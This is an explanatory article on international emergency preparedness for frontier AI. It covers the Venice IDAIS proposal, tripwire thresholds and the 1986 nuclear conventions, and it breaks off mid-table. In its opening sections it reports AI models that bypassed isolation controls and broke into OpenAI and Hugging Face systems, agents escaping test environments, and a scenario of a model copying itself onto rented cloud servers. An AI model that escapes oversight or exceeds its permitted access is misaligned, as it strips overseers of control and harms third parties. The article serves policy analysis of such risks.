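# International emergency preparedness agreements for frontier AI

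## What preparing for an AI emergency involves

An international emergency preparedness agreement for frontier AI commits states in advance to measures for detecting, reporting and responding to emergencies caused by advanced AI. States have had similar agreements for nuclear accidents since 1986, and for disease outbreaks for longer. For AI, the idea took its present form in September 2024, when scientists meeting in Venice urged governments to adopt a few minimum measures, such as registering models and reporting incidents.

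Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents that run on them. An agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human involvement. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, defines the frontier by capability and sets no threshold for model size or computing power. This definition will not go out of date, but it gives regulators no number to write into a law.

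### Three kinds of emergency

Most discussion concerns misuse, loss of control, or the failure of systems on which many countries depend.

In a case of misuse, the model follows the instructions of a user who wants to mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. In a March 2026 report on AI crises, Chatham House, a London policy institute, gives the example of a model solving the one technical problem that had kept somebody from carrying out a biochemical attack.

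Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside its operators' control and they cannot readily stop it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a small real example. The company was testing its models' hacking ability, with some safeguards reduced to reveal the full risk. The models bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on the definition. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research institute RAND, requires only that human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI and that the unintended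 consequences could be catastrophic. Gruetzemacher (2026) uses a stricter definition from that year's International AI Safety Report, which requires the system to be outside anyone's control and also considers how hard it would be to regain control. The OpenAI incident is closer to RAND's definition.

The third danger is that a fault in a widely used model could spread through the organisations that rely on it, even with no malicious user or wayward agent involved. A faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike spread in this way in July 2024. It did not involve AI, but it grounded flights, disrupted hospitals and paralysed financial institutions around the world. Chatham House lists financial markets frozen by cascading AI failures among the forms a crisis might take.

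### Incident, emergency and crisis

The official definitions of these words differ slightly. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's crisis management manual, defines an incident as an event that is, or could lead to, a disruption, loss or emergency. It defines an emergency as an event or situation that causes or may cause serious damage to human welfare, to the environment, or to national security through war or terrorism. Because the definition includes events that "may cause" damage, the government can act before anyone is harmed. The national security clause covers only war and terrorism, so an escaped model would probably have to qualify as an emergency through its threat to human welfare.

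The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, defines "incident" more narrowly. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* classes an event as an AI hazard if it could plausibly lead to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights or damage to property, and as an AI incident only once the harm occurs. Qiao and colleagues also reserve "incident" for events with actual consequences. So a model that escapes but is caught by its developer before it does any damage is an incident in the British vocabulary and a hazard in the OECD's. A treaty that required states to report "incidents" would cover this near miss only under the British definition.

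British officials use "emergency" and "crisis" interchangeably. Chatham House uses "crisis" in a more political sense, to mean the point at which doing nothing is clearly worse for governments than cooperating. An emergency need not become a crisis in this sense if someone contains it in time.

There is no agreed point at which an AI incident becomes an emergency. Somani and colleagues found no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' published safety frameworks. The time available to respond will also vary widely. The UK government distinguishes "rising tide" emergencies, which give days, weeks or months of notice, such as a new disease spreading abroad, from "rapid onset" ones, such as a cyberattack on hospitals. AI could cause both kinds. Test results might show over several months that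 models are getting close to being useful to a bioweapon maker, or an agent could break out of its test environment overnight.

### Prevention and preparedness

Prevention means making an emergency less likely, for example by testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, training it to refuse certain requests and guarding it against theft. Preparedness means planning on the assumption that some of these measures will fail. It consists of arrangements for detecting the failure, notifying those who need to know, containing the damage and recovering afterwards.

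*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an unreleased frontier model copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. At present, the developer would most likely be the one to notice, because detection relies on companies' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking. The developer then has to know which office to call, and that office has to decide whether to alert other states. Stopping the model may require legal power to enter the cloud provider's systems or to order a shutdown. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough to contain such a system, and that containment may fail altogether if it has gained significant resources before anyone detects it. Recovery would mean restoring services and working out what went wrong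 in order to improve the next response.

Not all writers use "preparedness" in this sense. In an early study of the US federal government, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used it to mean the ability to detect and prepare for time-sensitive national security threats from AI. In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2025) compare their subject to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, so much of what they call preparedness is prevention. Chinese law encourages this overlap by dividing emergency management into four phases and putting prevention and preparedness together in the first. The UK government separates the two and treats preparation as developing emergency plans and capabilities.

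The main argument for preparedness is that AI risks are hard to predict. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a December 2026 OECD blog article by three outside experts, opens with recent cases in which agents from Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google escaped their test environments. It argues that governments cannot reliably estimate how likely or how severe many AI risks are, and should therefore reduce vulnerabilities and limit how far harm can spread. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life. Yet Gruetzemacher finds very little work on what to do once a system is outside human control.

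Governments can also prepare for the wrong emergency. Mengesha and colleagues note that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a virus that people without symptoms could spread. They recommend asking which government capabilities would help across many different scenarios. In a pilot, they rated 13 capabilities from a list of 65 and judged that all but one would generally need to be built up beforehand. They also found that in some loss-of-control scenarios 12 of the 13 had no realistic substitute, so a single gap could make the whole response fail. Each capability received at most two ratings, all from within the team, and the researchers treat the numbers as tentative. The dependence of one step on another is easier to believe than the exact count, because learning of an escaped model does little good if a government has no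 power to act against it.

### Why one state cannot prepare alone

The US and China dominate AI development, but people in nearly every country use AI. A government elsewhere may have millions of citizens using a model and no authority over the company that runs it. It will also tend to learn of problems late. Private companies control most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail, as Chatham House points out, and governments cannot coordinate against threats they don't know about. The harm may also fall on people who don't use the model. OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, and that company could just as easily have been on another continent.

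Copying makes an AI emergency harder to contain. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the file can run it on suitable hardware anywhere. Developers of open-weight models publish this file for download and cannot take it back. A stolen model, or one that copied itself to outside computers, could cross a border as quickly as other data. A state can more easily cut off a model's computing power when the computers are on its own territory. A country harmed by a model might therefore need a warning from one foreign government and a shutdown order from another.

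Few states seem ready to give or receive such help. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses. They also found evident gaps in emergency response and cross-border exercises. The assessment relied on public information up to the end of August 2026, so a government with a good but secret plan would have scored badly.

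Part of the explanation may be economic. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that preparedness has the structure of a public good. Everyone gains when somebody contains an accident, whether or not they helped. The burden falls on the few who must slow their development, narrow what they release or keep capacity standing by, and each of them has a reason to wait for the others. Competition also rewards speed. Companies resist written triggers because a vague commitment leaves them more room to bargain with regulators and rivals. If a trigger is badly set, false alarms erode trust and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up. Mengesha also cites experiments modelled on climate negotiations, in which players together had to contribute enough to avert a catastrophe. When they did not know how much was enough, cooperation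 collapsed, even among people who wanted it to succeed.

Mengesha writes mostly about companies, but much of the argument also applies to states. If one government pays for round-the-clock monitoring, its neighbours benefit from the warnings without paying. The argument applies less well to the largest powers, which host the developers and have so much to lose that they might still find it worthwhile to pay alone. It also rests on theory and analogy, and does not measure how large the shortfall is. Mengesha still considers prevention most important for risks to human survival and does not want to take effort away from it, but argues that additional effort may do more good in preparedness. Since a global agreement looks unrealistic given current mistrust, Mengesha would start with small groups of willing states and companies that file their response plans in a shared registry.

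### Who would answer the call

An AI safety authority is a public body that a state makes responsible for testing, supervising or responding to advanced AI, whether or not it has legal powers. Several kinds of body fit this definition. AI safety institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, research and test models. Many have agreements with developers that give them access, but they usually cannot compel a company to do anything. Regulators can compel companies to follow rules. The European Commission enforces the EU's AI Act, and the Cyberspace Administration of China requires providers of many public-facing AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Cyber agencies, such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, deal with intrusions into computer systems. Civil emergency agencies, such as the Federal Emergency Management Agency in the US,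 deal with the effects of an emergency on people, whatever its cause.

An escaped model could concern all of them, and it is often unclear which would take charge. Britain has this problem despite its elaborate emergency system, which assigns each type of emergency to a lead department. The UK government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023) lists 46 types, from drought to dam failure. AI is not among them, although the published list omits a few risks for reasons of national security. The Treasury would lead if an AI system disrupted the banks, and the science and technology department would lead if it disrupted telephone networks. But no department is clearly responsible for a model that has escaped onto rented servers and not yet disrupted anything. In unclear cases, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on who should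 lead and coordinates the response in the meantime. That is a reasonable fallback at home, but a foreign government trying to pass on a warning might not know whom to contact. Three years after the list was published, Mengesha and colleagues still found no body responsible for working out, across departments, what an AI emergency would require.

The US has a similar gap. According to The Future Society, an AI policy nonprofit, there is no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold, even though California and New York, like the EU, have passed incident reporting laws. Such laws depend on the office that receives the report to trace the problem, contain it and repair the damage.

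Chatham House would give the safety institutes a formal role in crises, because they have the expertise and the contacts with developers. It concedes that politicians would first have to deal with the competing claims of other national bodies. Companies may also share less with an institute once it can give them orders.

### Six questions to ask of any arrangement

States that want to divide this work among themselves have to settle a few practical questions. The same questions apply to a treaty on reactor accidents and a hotline about AI, so the two can be compared.

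1. Who convenes? Somebody has to bring the states together to prepare, and again on the day, when there may be no time to argue about the chair.
2. Who must notify whom? A company may owe a report to its own government without that government owing anything to its neighbours.
3. What triggers the duty? It could be harm already done, a near miss, or a dangerous ability that turns up in testing. The earlier the trigger, the more false alarms there will be.
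4. How fast must the notice go out? A deadline of two weeks may suit an inquiry into a faulty product and would be useless against a model that is copying itself.
5. Who stays outside? An agreement without the US or China would miss many of the leading developers, and one limited to governments might miss the companies that hold the evidence.
6. What happens when a state does not comply? A government that reports promptly may pay for it in embarrassment or lost business, while one that keeps quiet may never face any consequence at all.

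## The 2024 Venice proposal

In September 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met for three days in Venice and signed a short statement asking governments to prepare together for an AI emergency. The meeting was the third of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), run by the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit project. Three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, signed: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, who joined remotely. So did Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice minister of foreign affairs; Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland; and the director of Singapore's AI safety institute. Few signatories came from the companies that build frontier AI. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists one employee of a large American developer, Sam Bowman of Anthropic, and the chief scientist of the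 Chinese company Zhipu AI.

The signatories could advise governments but not commit them. One signatory, the governance expert Gillian Hadfield, described the problem to the New York Times reporter Meaghan Tobin, asking "who are you going to call?" if somebody detected a model that had started to improve itself.

### From red lines to preparedness

At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists urged governments to prevent worst-case outcomes and rein in reckless competition. They also called for an international process to coordinate on advanced AI, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. They met again in Beijing in March 2024 and issued a second statement. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out five red lines, meaning behaviours or capabilities that an AI system must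 never have or show. No system should:

- be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions
- be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm
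- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines

Three of the five red lines forbid a system from having a certain ability, even if it never uses it, so a developer could cross one in the laboratory without harming anyone. The scientists set no numerical thresholds for terms such as "unduly", "substantially" and "serious". The organisers reported in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that Chinese officials responded enthusiastically.

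Agreeing on a red line does not settle who should monitor for violations or how they should respond. The organisers wrote in *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) that the Venice meeting focused on mechanisms for enforcing the Beijing red lines. The resulting statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), recommends emergency preparedness agreements, a safety assurance framework for developers, and independent research on safety and verification.

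### The order of events

Under the proposal, each state would set up an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents on its territory. An international body would bring these authorities together, and they would write a global contingency plan. The body would also "ensure" that states adopt a minimal set of preparedness measures. The signatories did not explain how the body would do this or who would run it, and Futurism pointed out at the time that they had not said whether it would be part of the United Nations.

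The authorities would also help one another write and audit safety rules. IDAIS gives no date for the audits. The reprint in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* uses the phrase "eventual auditing", which would let a wary government join the discussions long before anyone inspected its rules.

Over time, the body could set standards for how to verify that developers and states are doing what they say. States could then hold one another to the standards with incentives and penalties. The only example given is closing foreign markets to countries that ignore the standards. The scientists had demanded this penalty outright in Beijing and tied it to an international audit, but six months later they presented it as an option for a later stage.

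Some evidence supports using trade in this way. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, cite research showing that treaties have worked better when they concern trade or finance and contain enforcement mechanisms. But the penalty would be hard to use against the US or China, because the countries imposing it would cut themselves off from many of the best models.

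At the last stage, states would create a regime to prevent the development of models that could pose global catastrophic risks, so the signatories did not think preparedness was enough. They called the international body an initial coordination mechanism.

The safety assurance framework is mostly about prevention. Before deploying a model with capabilities above a set level, a developer would have to give its national authority a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it. The framework also includes early-warning thresholds, levels of capability that suggest a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. For models above them, states could require independent experts to approve the safety case before any more training or deployment.

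The research funds would pay for the verification tools that the rest of the plan needs. A state currently has few ways to check another state's claims about its models without seeing commercial or military secrets. IDAIS wants methods that protect these secrets, possibly including mechanisms built into AI chips, and wants the funds to grow to a significant fraction of global spending on AI research and development. The market penalties depend on this work because states must be able to detect a breach to punish it fairly.

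### The minimum measures

The Venice statement lists preparedness measures twice, and the lists differ. One includes registration, disclosure, incident reporting, tripwires and contingency plans. The other covers what the international body would ensure. It names only registration, disclosure and tripwires as examples, and leaves experts and safety authorities to establish incident reporting and contingency plans. It is therefore unclear whether a state could refuse to report incidents and remain a member in good standing.

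Model registration is a duty to tell a public authority that a model above a set threshold is in training or in use. A government cannot test a model, or order anyone to switch it off, if it does not know the model exists. To keep a register, a state needs a law requiring developers to report and a way to catch those who don't. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building registration on reports about large data centres and large foreign cloud computing jobs. Belfield argues that this is feasible because frontier training needs huge and visible infrastructure, and many steps in the supply chain for AI chips involve only one to three companies. A country without such data centres could register the models its people use, but it would depend on other governments to learn which models were in training.

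The signatories did not say how large a model must be before a developer has to register it. Most proposals measure size by the number of computing operations used in training. The proposals Scholefield and colleagues reviewed set thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, while a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. By Belfield's figures, GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ operations and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵. The lowest threshold would therefore have covered GPT-2, which is harmless by today's standards, and the US threshold would have missed GPT-4. Any threshold will also go out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

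Disclosure is the vaguest of the five, because IDAIS never says what a developer would have to disclose or to whom. Belfield lists the information governments had begun to ask for: planned training runs, protection against theft, large data centres and the results of safety tests. An authority would need staff who can interpret this material and a secure place to keep it, since a detailed account of how a model helps with weapons would be dangerous if it leaked. It would also have to interpret test results cautiously, since the UK's institute, quoted by Scholefield and colleagues, says that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe.

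Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about defined kinds of failure or harm within a set time. The state needs investigators, the legal power to demand a company's records, and an office that can receive reports at any hour. The Venice signatories suggested central databases of incidents but did not define "incident", set a time limit, or say that a government receiving a report must warn other governments. Scholefield and colleagues think people may act only after concrete harm, so a public record of incidents could gradually build support for stronger measures.

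A tripwire requires someone to take a particular action when a measurable sign, chosen in advance, appears. People can therefore debate the response before any company has a finished product to defend. To use a tripwire, a state needs testers with access to the models, a test that others accept, and the power to compel the action. The word "tripwire" appears twice in the Venice statement, without a definition or example. The early-warning thresholds in the safety assurance framework are the closest equivalent, because a developer whose model exceeds one could need outside approval before going further.

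A contingency plan sets out who does what, and with what authority, in a given emergency. It is of little use unless a state already has officials who can make the decisions, a legal way to cut off a model's computing power and a current list of contacts abroad. The signatories wanted the national authorities to write a global plan together. They did not say who could activate it, or whether it could oblige a government to shut down a model it wanted to keep running.

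### A tripwire from start to finish

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a specific tripwire for hacking ability, based on whether an AI agent can complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Testers fix the number of attempts in advance, use the same supporting software every time, and allow 100 million tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, so a model that fails with a low limit might succeed with a higher one. Once the rate of complete attacks is distinguishable from zero, the developer must apply enhanced safeguards.

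The first two models to complete the attack came out in April 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two out of ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in three out of ten in a report that month and six out of ten in a later evaluation. OpenAI's published policy had a threshold for hacking ability. The company judged that GPT-5.5 had reached it, added safeguards, set up a programme of restricted access for trusted users and published the test results. Anthropic's policy had no such threshold, so it required no action in response to Mythos Preview's stronger result. Anthropic did limit the model to selected organisations, as Epoch AI noted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), but it did so voluntarily.

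Under the Venice proposal, the national authority would also learn of such a result. It could make the developer submit a safety case and stop further training or release until independent experts had approved it. The proposal would not oblige the authority to tell its counterparts abroad.

A single lucky run can produce the sign, although Anterola and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. With the kind of interval they use, the lower end is above zero whenever there has been at least one success. A model that completes the attack once in twenty attempts on average has a chance of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of showing the sign in ten attempts, so two authorities could test it honestly and reach opposite conclusions.

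The researchers require the lower end of the interval to exceed zero because zero is harder to dispute than a figure such as 5%, which someone would have to justify. With a 5% threshold, GPT-5.5 would no longer trigger the warning, since its interval runs from about 3% to 56%. Zero seems sensible for a first warning, provided that the first response is one a government can tolerate after a false alarm.

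### Where the line should lie

Developers have already set such thresholds for themselves. Anterola and colleagues compare the wording of three companies' policies, published between April 2025 and April 2026. This table paraphrases the thresholds. Where a company has two for biological weapons, the table gives the lower one, and for cyberattacks it omits OpenAI's higher level.

| Danger | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
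|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | The model automates complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or automates finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | None |
| Biological weapons | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm at severe scale | The model significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds |
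| Automated AI research | A generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | AI progress accelerates substantially from historical rates | AI progress is twice as fast as expected, plausibly because of automation |

OpenAI assesses cyberattack risk by what a model can do, while Google DeepMind considers how much harm would follow. The same model could therefore exceed OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's, even if both companies applied their policies correctly.

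The wording on biological weapons is closer, but nobody has a good enough test. Deliberate, sophisticated attacks are so rare that researchers cannot check their estimates against history. In Anthropic's own trials, help from Claude Opus 4.5 raised experts' scores by a factor of 1.97, just below the company's preset mark of 2, and its successor then did slightly worse. Anthropic used small samples and gave no confidence intervals, so both results may be noise. The company has also conceded that many models already give the "significant help" described in its higher threshold, if the text is read literally, and said it would probably rewrite it. A company can make that change alone, but states that had signed a treaty with the same wording would have to negotiate it. Anterola and colleagues decline to propose a working threshold for biology until better evidence exists.

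For automated AI research they do propose a number. The wire trips if a company's models improve at least five times faster than the past trend over at least three months. The speed is the gain in score on a combined index of AI benchmarks, divided by the time between two releases:

speed = (new score − earlier score) ÷ (new release date − earlier release date)

Claude Mythos Preview scored about 161, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 134 days earlier, scored about 145, a gain of roughly 43.6 points a year. The baseline, taken from two older Claude models, is 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before. A score of about 175 would have triggered the tripwire.

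The factor of five comes from OpenAI's policy. The researchers chose it because it is the least demanding of the three companies' thresholds, so all three should be able to accept it. The drawback is a late warning, since a model's contribution to research shows up only in later models. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower.

Uncertainty about where the real danger begins may do more damage than differences in wording, as climate experiments by the economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg suggest. Players who know the threshold for catastrophe can see that contributing less may bring it on, while players who don't know it can each hope that contributing a little less will make no difference. Governments deciding how much to restrain AI development don't know the threshold either.

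One reply is that states can agree on how to respond to a risk without agreeing on how likely it is. A government that expects loss of control within two years and one that thinks it fanciful could both accept that a model able to break into a company's network needs tighter security. IDAIS similarly asked states to agree on measures for advanced AI systems "regardless of their development timescale".

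The hacking tripwire, for example, depends only on an observed change from no complete attacks to some, so two states could keep it even if they rejected Anterola and colleagues' estimate of expected harm. That estimate is about $68 billion a year for letting the public use a model as capable as Mythos Preview. They multiply the number of attacks by the chance that each succeeds and the damage done by each success, then subtract the harm expected without AI. Many of the inputs are their own judgements, and the baseline of $500 billion in annual cybercrime damage could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

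The reply is most convincing when the agreed response is undemanding. A government that thinks disaster unlikely loses little by sending a notice or running more tests. If it has to halt a training run that cost billions, it will still want to debate how likely disaster is. Crossing an agreed line also does not itself trigger the catastrophe, as crossing the known threshold did in the experiments, so other states would have to punish violations. The Venice signatories left penalties to be decided later.

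### Treaties with more power

Several other proposals would start with stronger powers. Scholefield and colleagues argue for a treaty that allows AI development above a computing threshold only under strict conditions. A network of AI safety institutes would test models at intervals during training, and auditors would examine developers' security and management. If the institutes judged a model's risk unacceptable, states would have to ensure that developers paused work on it. Ideally, the treaty would also cover military models. It could not work without the US and China.

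The treaty's proponents argue that weaker arrangements, such as voluntary commitments and broad principles, do not give AI the oversight that other high-risk industries receive, and that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. A contingency plan does not remove this competitive pressure, since a well-prepared state could still race. But the treaty has a similar weakness, because each state would enforce a pause on its own territory. If the US or Chinese government disagreed with the institutes, the pause would depend on a government that opposed it.

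Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors civilian nuclear programmes. The agency would set safeguards, check that states follow them, and spread the benefits of AI. A companion agreement would let only compliant countries import the most advanced AI chips. Losing access to chips is a stronger threat than losing export markets, because a developer without chips cannot train a frontier model. The threat works only while a few suppliers control the chips and better models need more of them. Belfield accepts that large gains in efficiency, or advances in training across scattered computers, would weaken the plan. He also accepts that building these institutions may take years or decades.

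The most restrictive proposals would halt development beyond a certain point to prevent AI that humans cannot control. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review would prohibit any training run above 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Another proposal would ban development above an "unacceptable" level of risk until adequate safety and control mechanisms exist. Testers cannot anticipate every dangerous ability or every way a model might cause harm, which is a weakness of tripwires that a cap on computing avoids. But the 2.5 × 10²⁵ limit is barely above GPT-4 and a quarter of what Belfield already treated as the frontier in 2024. Adopting it now would mean forbidding what leading companies already do, which is much harder than forbidding something nobody has tried.

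The Venice signatories shared Scholefield and colleagues' aim of preventing the most dangerous models, and differed from them mainly about where to begin. A government can set up an authority and a register without waiting for its rivals, and both remain useful if no treaty follows. A pause treaty would also need them, because inspectors have to know which models exist and whom to contact. Scholefield and colleagues themselves recommend incident reporting, audits and reports from cloud providers as groundwork for their treaty.

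However, the gradual approach does not require governments to take the next step. The Venice statement sets no dates, and a state could create a small institute, attend meetings and go no further. When the scientists met again in Shanghai in July 2025, they were still asking for an international body, this time to coordinate standards and verification for red lines. According to the organisers' summary in IDAIS, they called for verifiable red lines and for systems designed to be safe from the start. They were also more worried than before, writing that some AI systems already showed both the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them.

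## The nuclear accident conventions of 1986

The Venice signatories did not say how quickly a state must warn others about an AI incident, or what it must tell them. Governments dealt with both questions for nuclear accidents in 1986, in two conventions adopted five months after the Chernobyl explosion.

### From the explosion to the treaties

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. Contaminated air reached Sweden on Sunday and raised the readings at some permanent radiation monitoring stations, but the authorities did not start collecting the stations' data systematically until Monday.

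Monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant, on the Swedish coast, detected radioactivity on workers who had crossed open ground on their way out. The radiation protection authority heard about it at about 10 a.m. on Monday, according to the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986). Managers found nothing wrong with the reactors but sent about 800 people away as a precaution, the Kyiv Post recounts. Shortly after noon, defence researchers analysed an air filter from Stockholm. The mixture of radioactive substances showed that there had been a reactor accident, and wind data pointed to the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the researchers had five candidate sites, including Chernobyl.

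The researchers could work this fast because Sweden already had a network of sensitive air samplers, designed to verify bans on nuclear tests. Its emergency plans were less suited to an accident abroad. Apart from the national task force, they dealt only with accidents in Sweden's own nuclear industry and covered five of its 24 counties.

According to Time, Soviet officials denied for six hours that anything had happened at Chernobyl. At 9 p.m. a newsreader on Moscow television read a four-sentence statement that admitted an accident had damaged a reactor but did not mention radiation. A warning on the day of the explosion would have reached Sweden before the radioactive cloud did.

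On 21 May the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) decided to convene government experts to draft two agreements, as the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records. The agency's General Conference adopted both on 26 September.

The experts had earlier agreements and guidelines to work from. Four Nordic states and the IAEA had signed an agreement on mutual help after radiation accidents in 1963, and the agency had circulated model agreements in 1967. Several neighbouring European countries had since promised each other early warnings. France's agreements with Switzerland and West Germany covered any event that might spread radiation across the border, with an exception for military secrets, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1986). The IAEA had also published guidelines on emergency assistance in January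 1984, followed by *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

The Los Angeles Times (1986) noted that the Soviet Union had helped to draft the reporting guidelines, which became the basis for the new notification treaty. When a reporter asked Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, what difference the treaty would have made in April, he answered that "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation". The drafters therefore already had much of the technical content and mainly had to negotiate how far states would be bound by it.

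### What a state must report

The Convention on Early Notification applies when an accident releases, or is likely to release, radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border and could affect safety in another state. The convention sets no numerical threshold, so the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether it applies. The text, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), covers all nuclear reactors "wherever located", as well as fuel plants, waste facilities, nuclear transport and certain uses of radioactive material in medicine, industry and space.

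Nuclear weapons are not on the list. A state "may" report accidents outside the list but does not have to. Reporting is also optional for an accident that could not affect anyone abroad, however close it came to disaster. The duty to report can begin before any release, but only if a release is likely.

A state must send two kinds of message. It must first notify the countries that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith". This notice gives the nature, time and, where appropriate, exact location of the accident. The state can send it directly or through the IAEA, which must pass it on to the other parties, its own members and any other country at risk. The state must then promptly supply whatever it knows about:

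- the facility, the cause and how the accident is likely to develop
- the amount, composition and height of the release
- the weather, and radiation measurements relevant to other countries
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
- how the release is likely to behave over time

The state has to update these data as the emergency develops and may mark some of them as confidential. If an affected country asks for more, the state must respond promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable".

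A government that hides an accident has more to fear from exposure than from legal action. The convention sets no deadline in hours for reporting an accident and no penalty for failing to report one. States that disagree about a duty must first negotiate. If they have not settled the dispute after a year, either side can take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out of those procedures when it joined.

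The drafters also planned for states that might not join. If a party without nuclear activities borders a non-member that has a nuclear programme, it can ask the IAEA to study whether a radiation monitoring system would be feasible. With such a system, it could detect an accident without its neighbour's cooperation, as Sweden had done.

### Asking for help

Under the second treaty, a state can request help whether or not the accident began on its territory. It can ask another party, the IAEA or another international organisation, and should say what it needs. A government that receives a request must promptly say whether it can help and on what terms, but it has no duty to agree. To save time, states tell the IAEA in advance which experts and equipment they could lend. The IAEA now keeps these offers in a database called the Response and Assistance Network.

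The state that asked for help directs the operation on its own territory, unless the two sides agree otherwise. The helpers' government should consult the host and name someone to supervise the people and equipment it sends. Without these rules, a foreign team might refuse to come, or a host might refuse to let it in.

Most of the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) deals with payment and liability. Helpers can work for free, and when deciding whether to charge, they consider where the accident began and the needs of poorer countries. If they charge, the state that asked for help reimburses them. That state also gives them immunity from arrest and lawsuits over their work, handles third-party claims, and compensates them for deaths, injuries and lost equipment. The compensation and claims rules do not protect people who caused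 the damage through wilful misconduct. States can opt out of the main immunity and liability rules when they join.

These terms protect the helper, but they may seem unfair to a country harmed by another country's accident. The harmed country could have to pay for foreign experts to clean up contamination it did not cause. The treaty does not settle whether that country can recover the money from the state responsible.

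### Contact points, ratings and exercises

Each party must name a contact point that can send and receive warnings at any hour, and the IAEA keeps the list. The agency's Incident and Emergency Centre checks that a message is authentic, contacts the country concerned and forwards the warning. It also follows up unconfirmed reports. A technical team then looks for inconsistencies in the data and works out which countries might be affected.

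Officials use the seven-level International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale to tell the public how serious an event is. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents. Chernobyl is rated level 7. A state's duty to notify others depends on the danger across the border, not on the rating. This separation is sensible because an accurate rating requires information that may take weeks to gather.

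The IAEA tests the system every three to five years with large international exercises called ConvEx-3. In May 2005, 62 countries and eight international organisations took part in one based on an imaginary accident at Romania's Cernavodă plant. In the scenario, a fuel channel fitting failed, the containment building did not seal, and radioactive material escaped. The plant's operators put the chance of such an accident at less than two in ten billion per year, but the organisers needed one severe enough to test neighbouring countries' plans.

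The IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2005) Exercise Report* (2005) allows the first warning to be followed minute by minute:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:00 | The accident begins |
| 03:03 | The containment fails to seal and the release starts |
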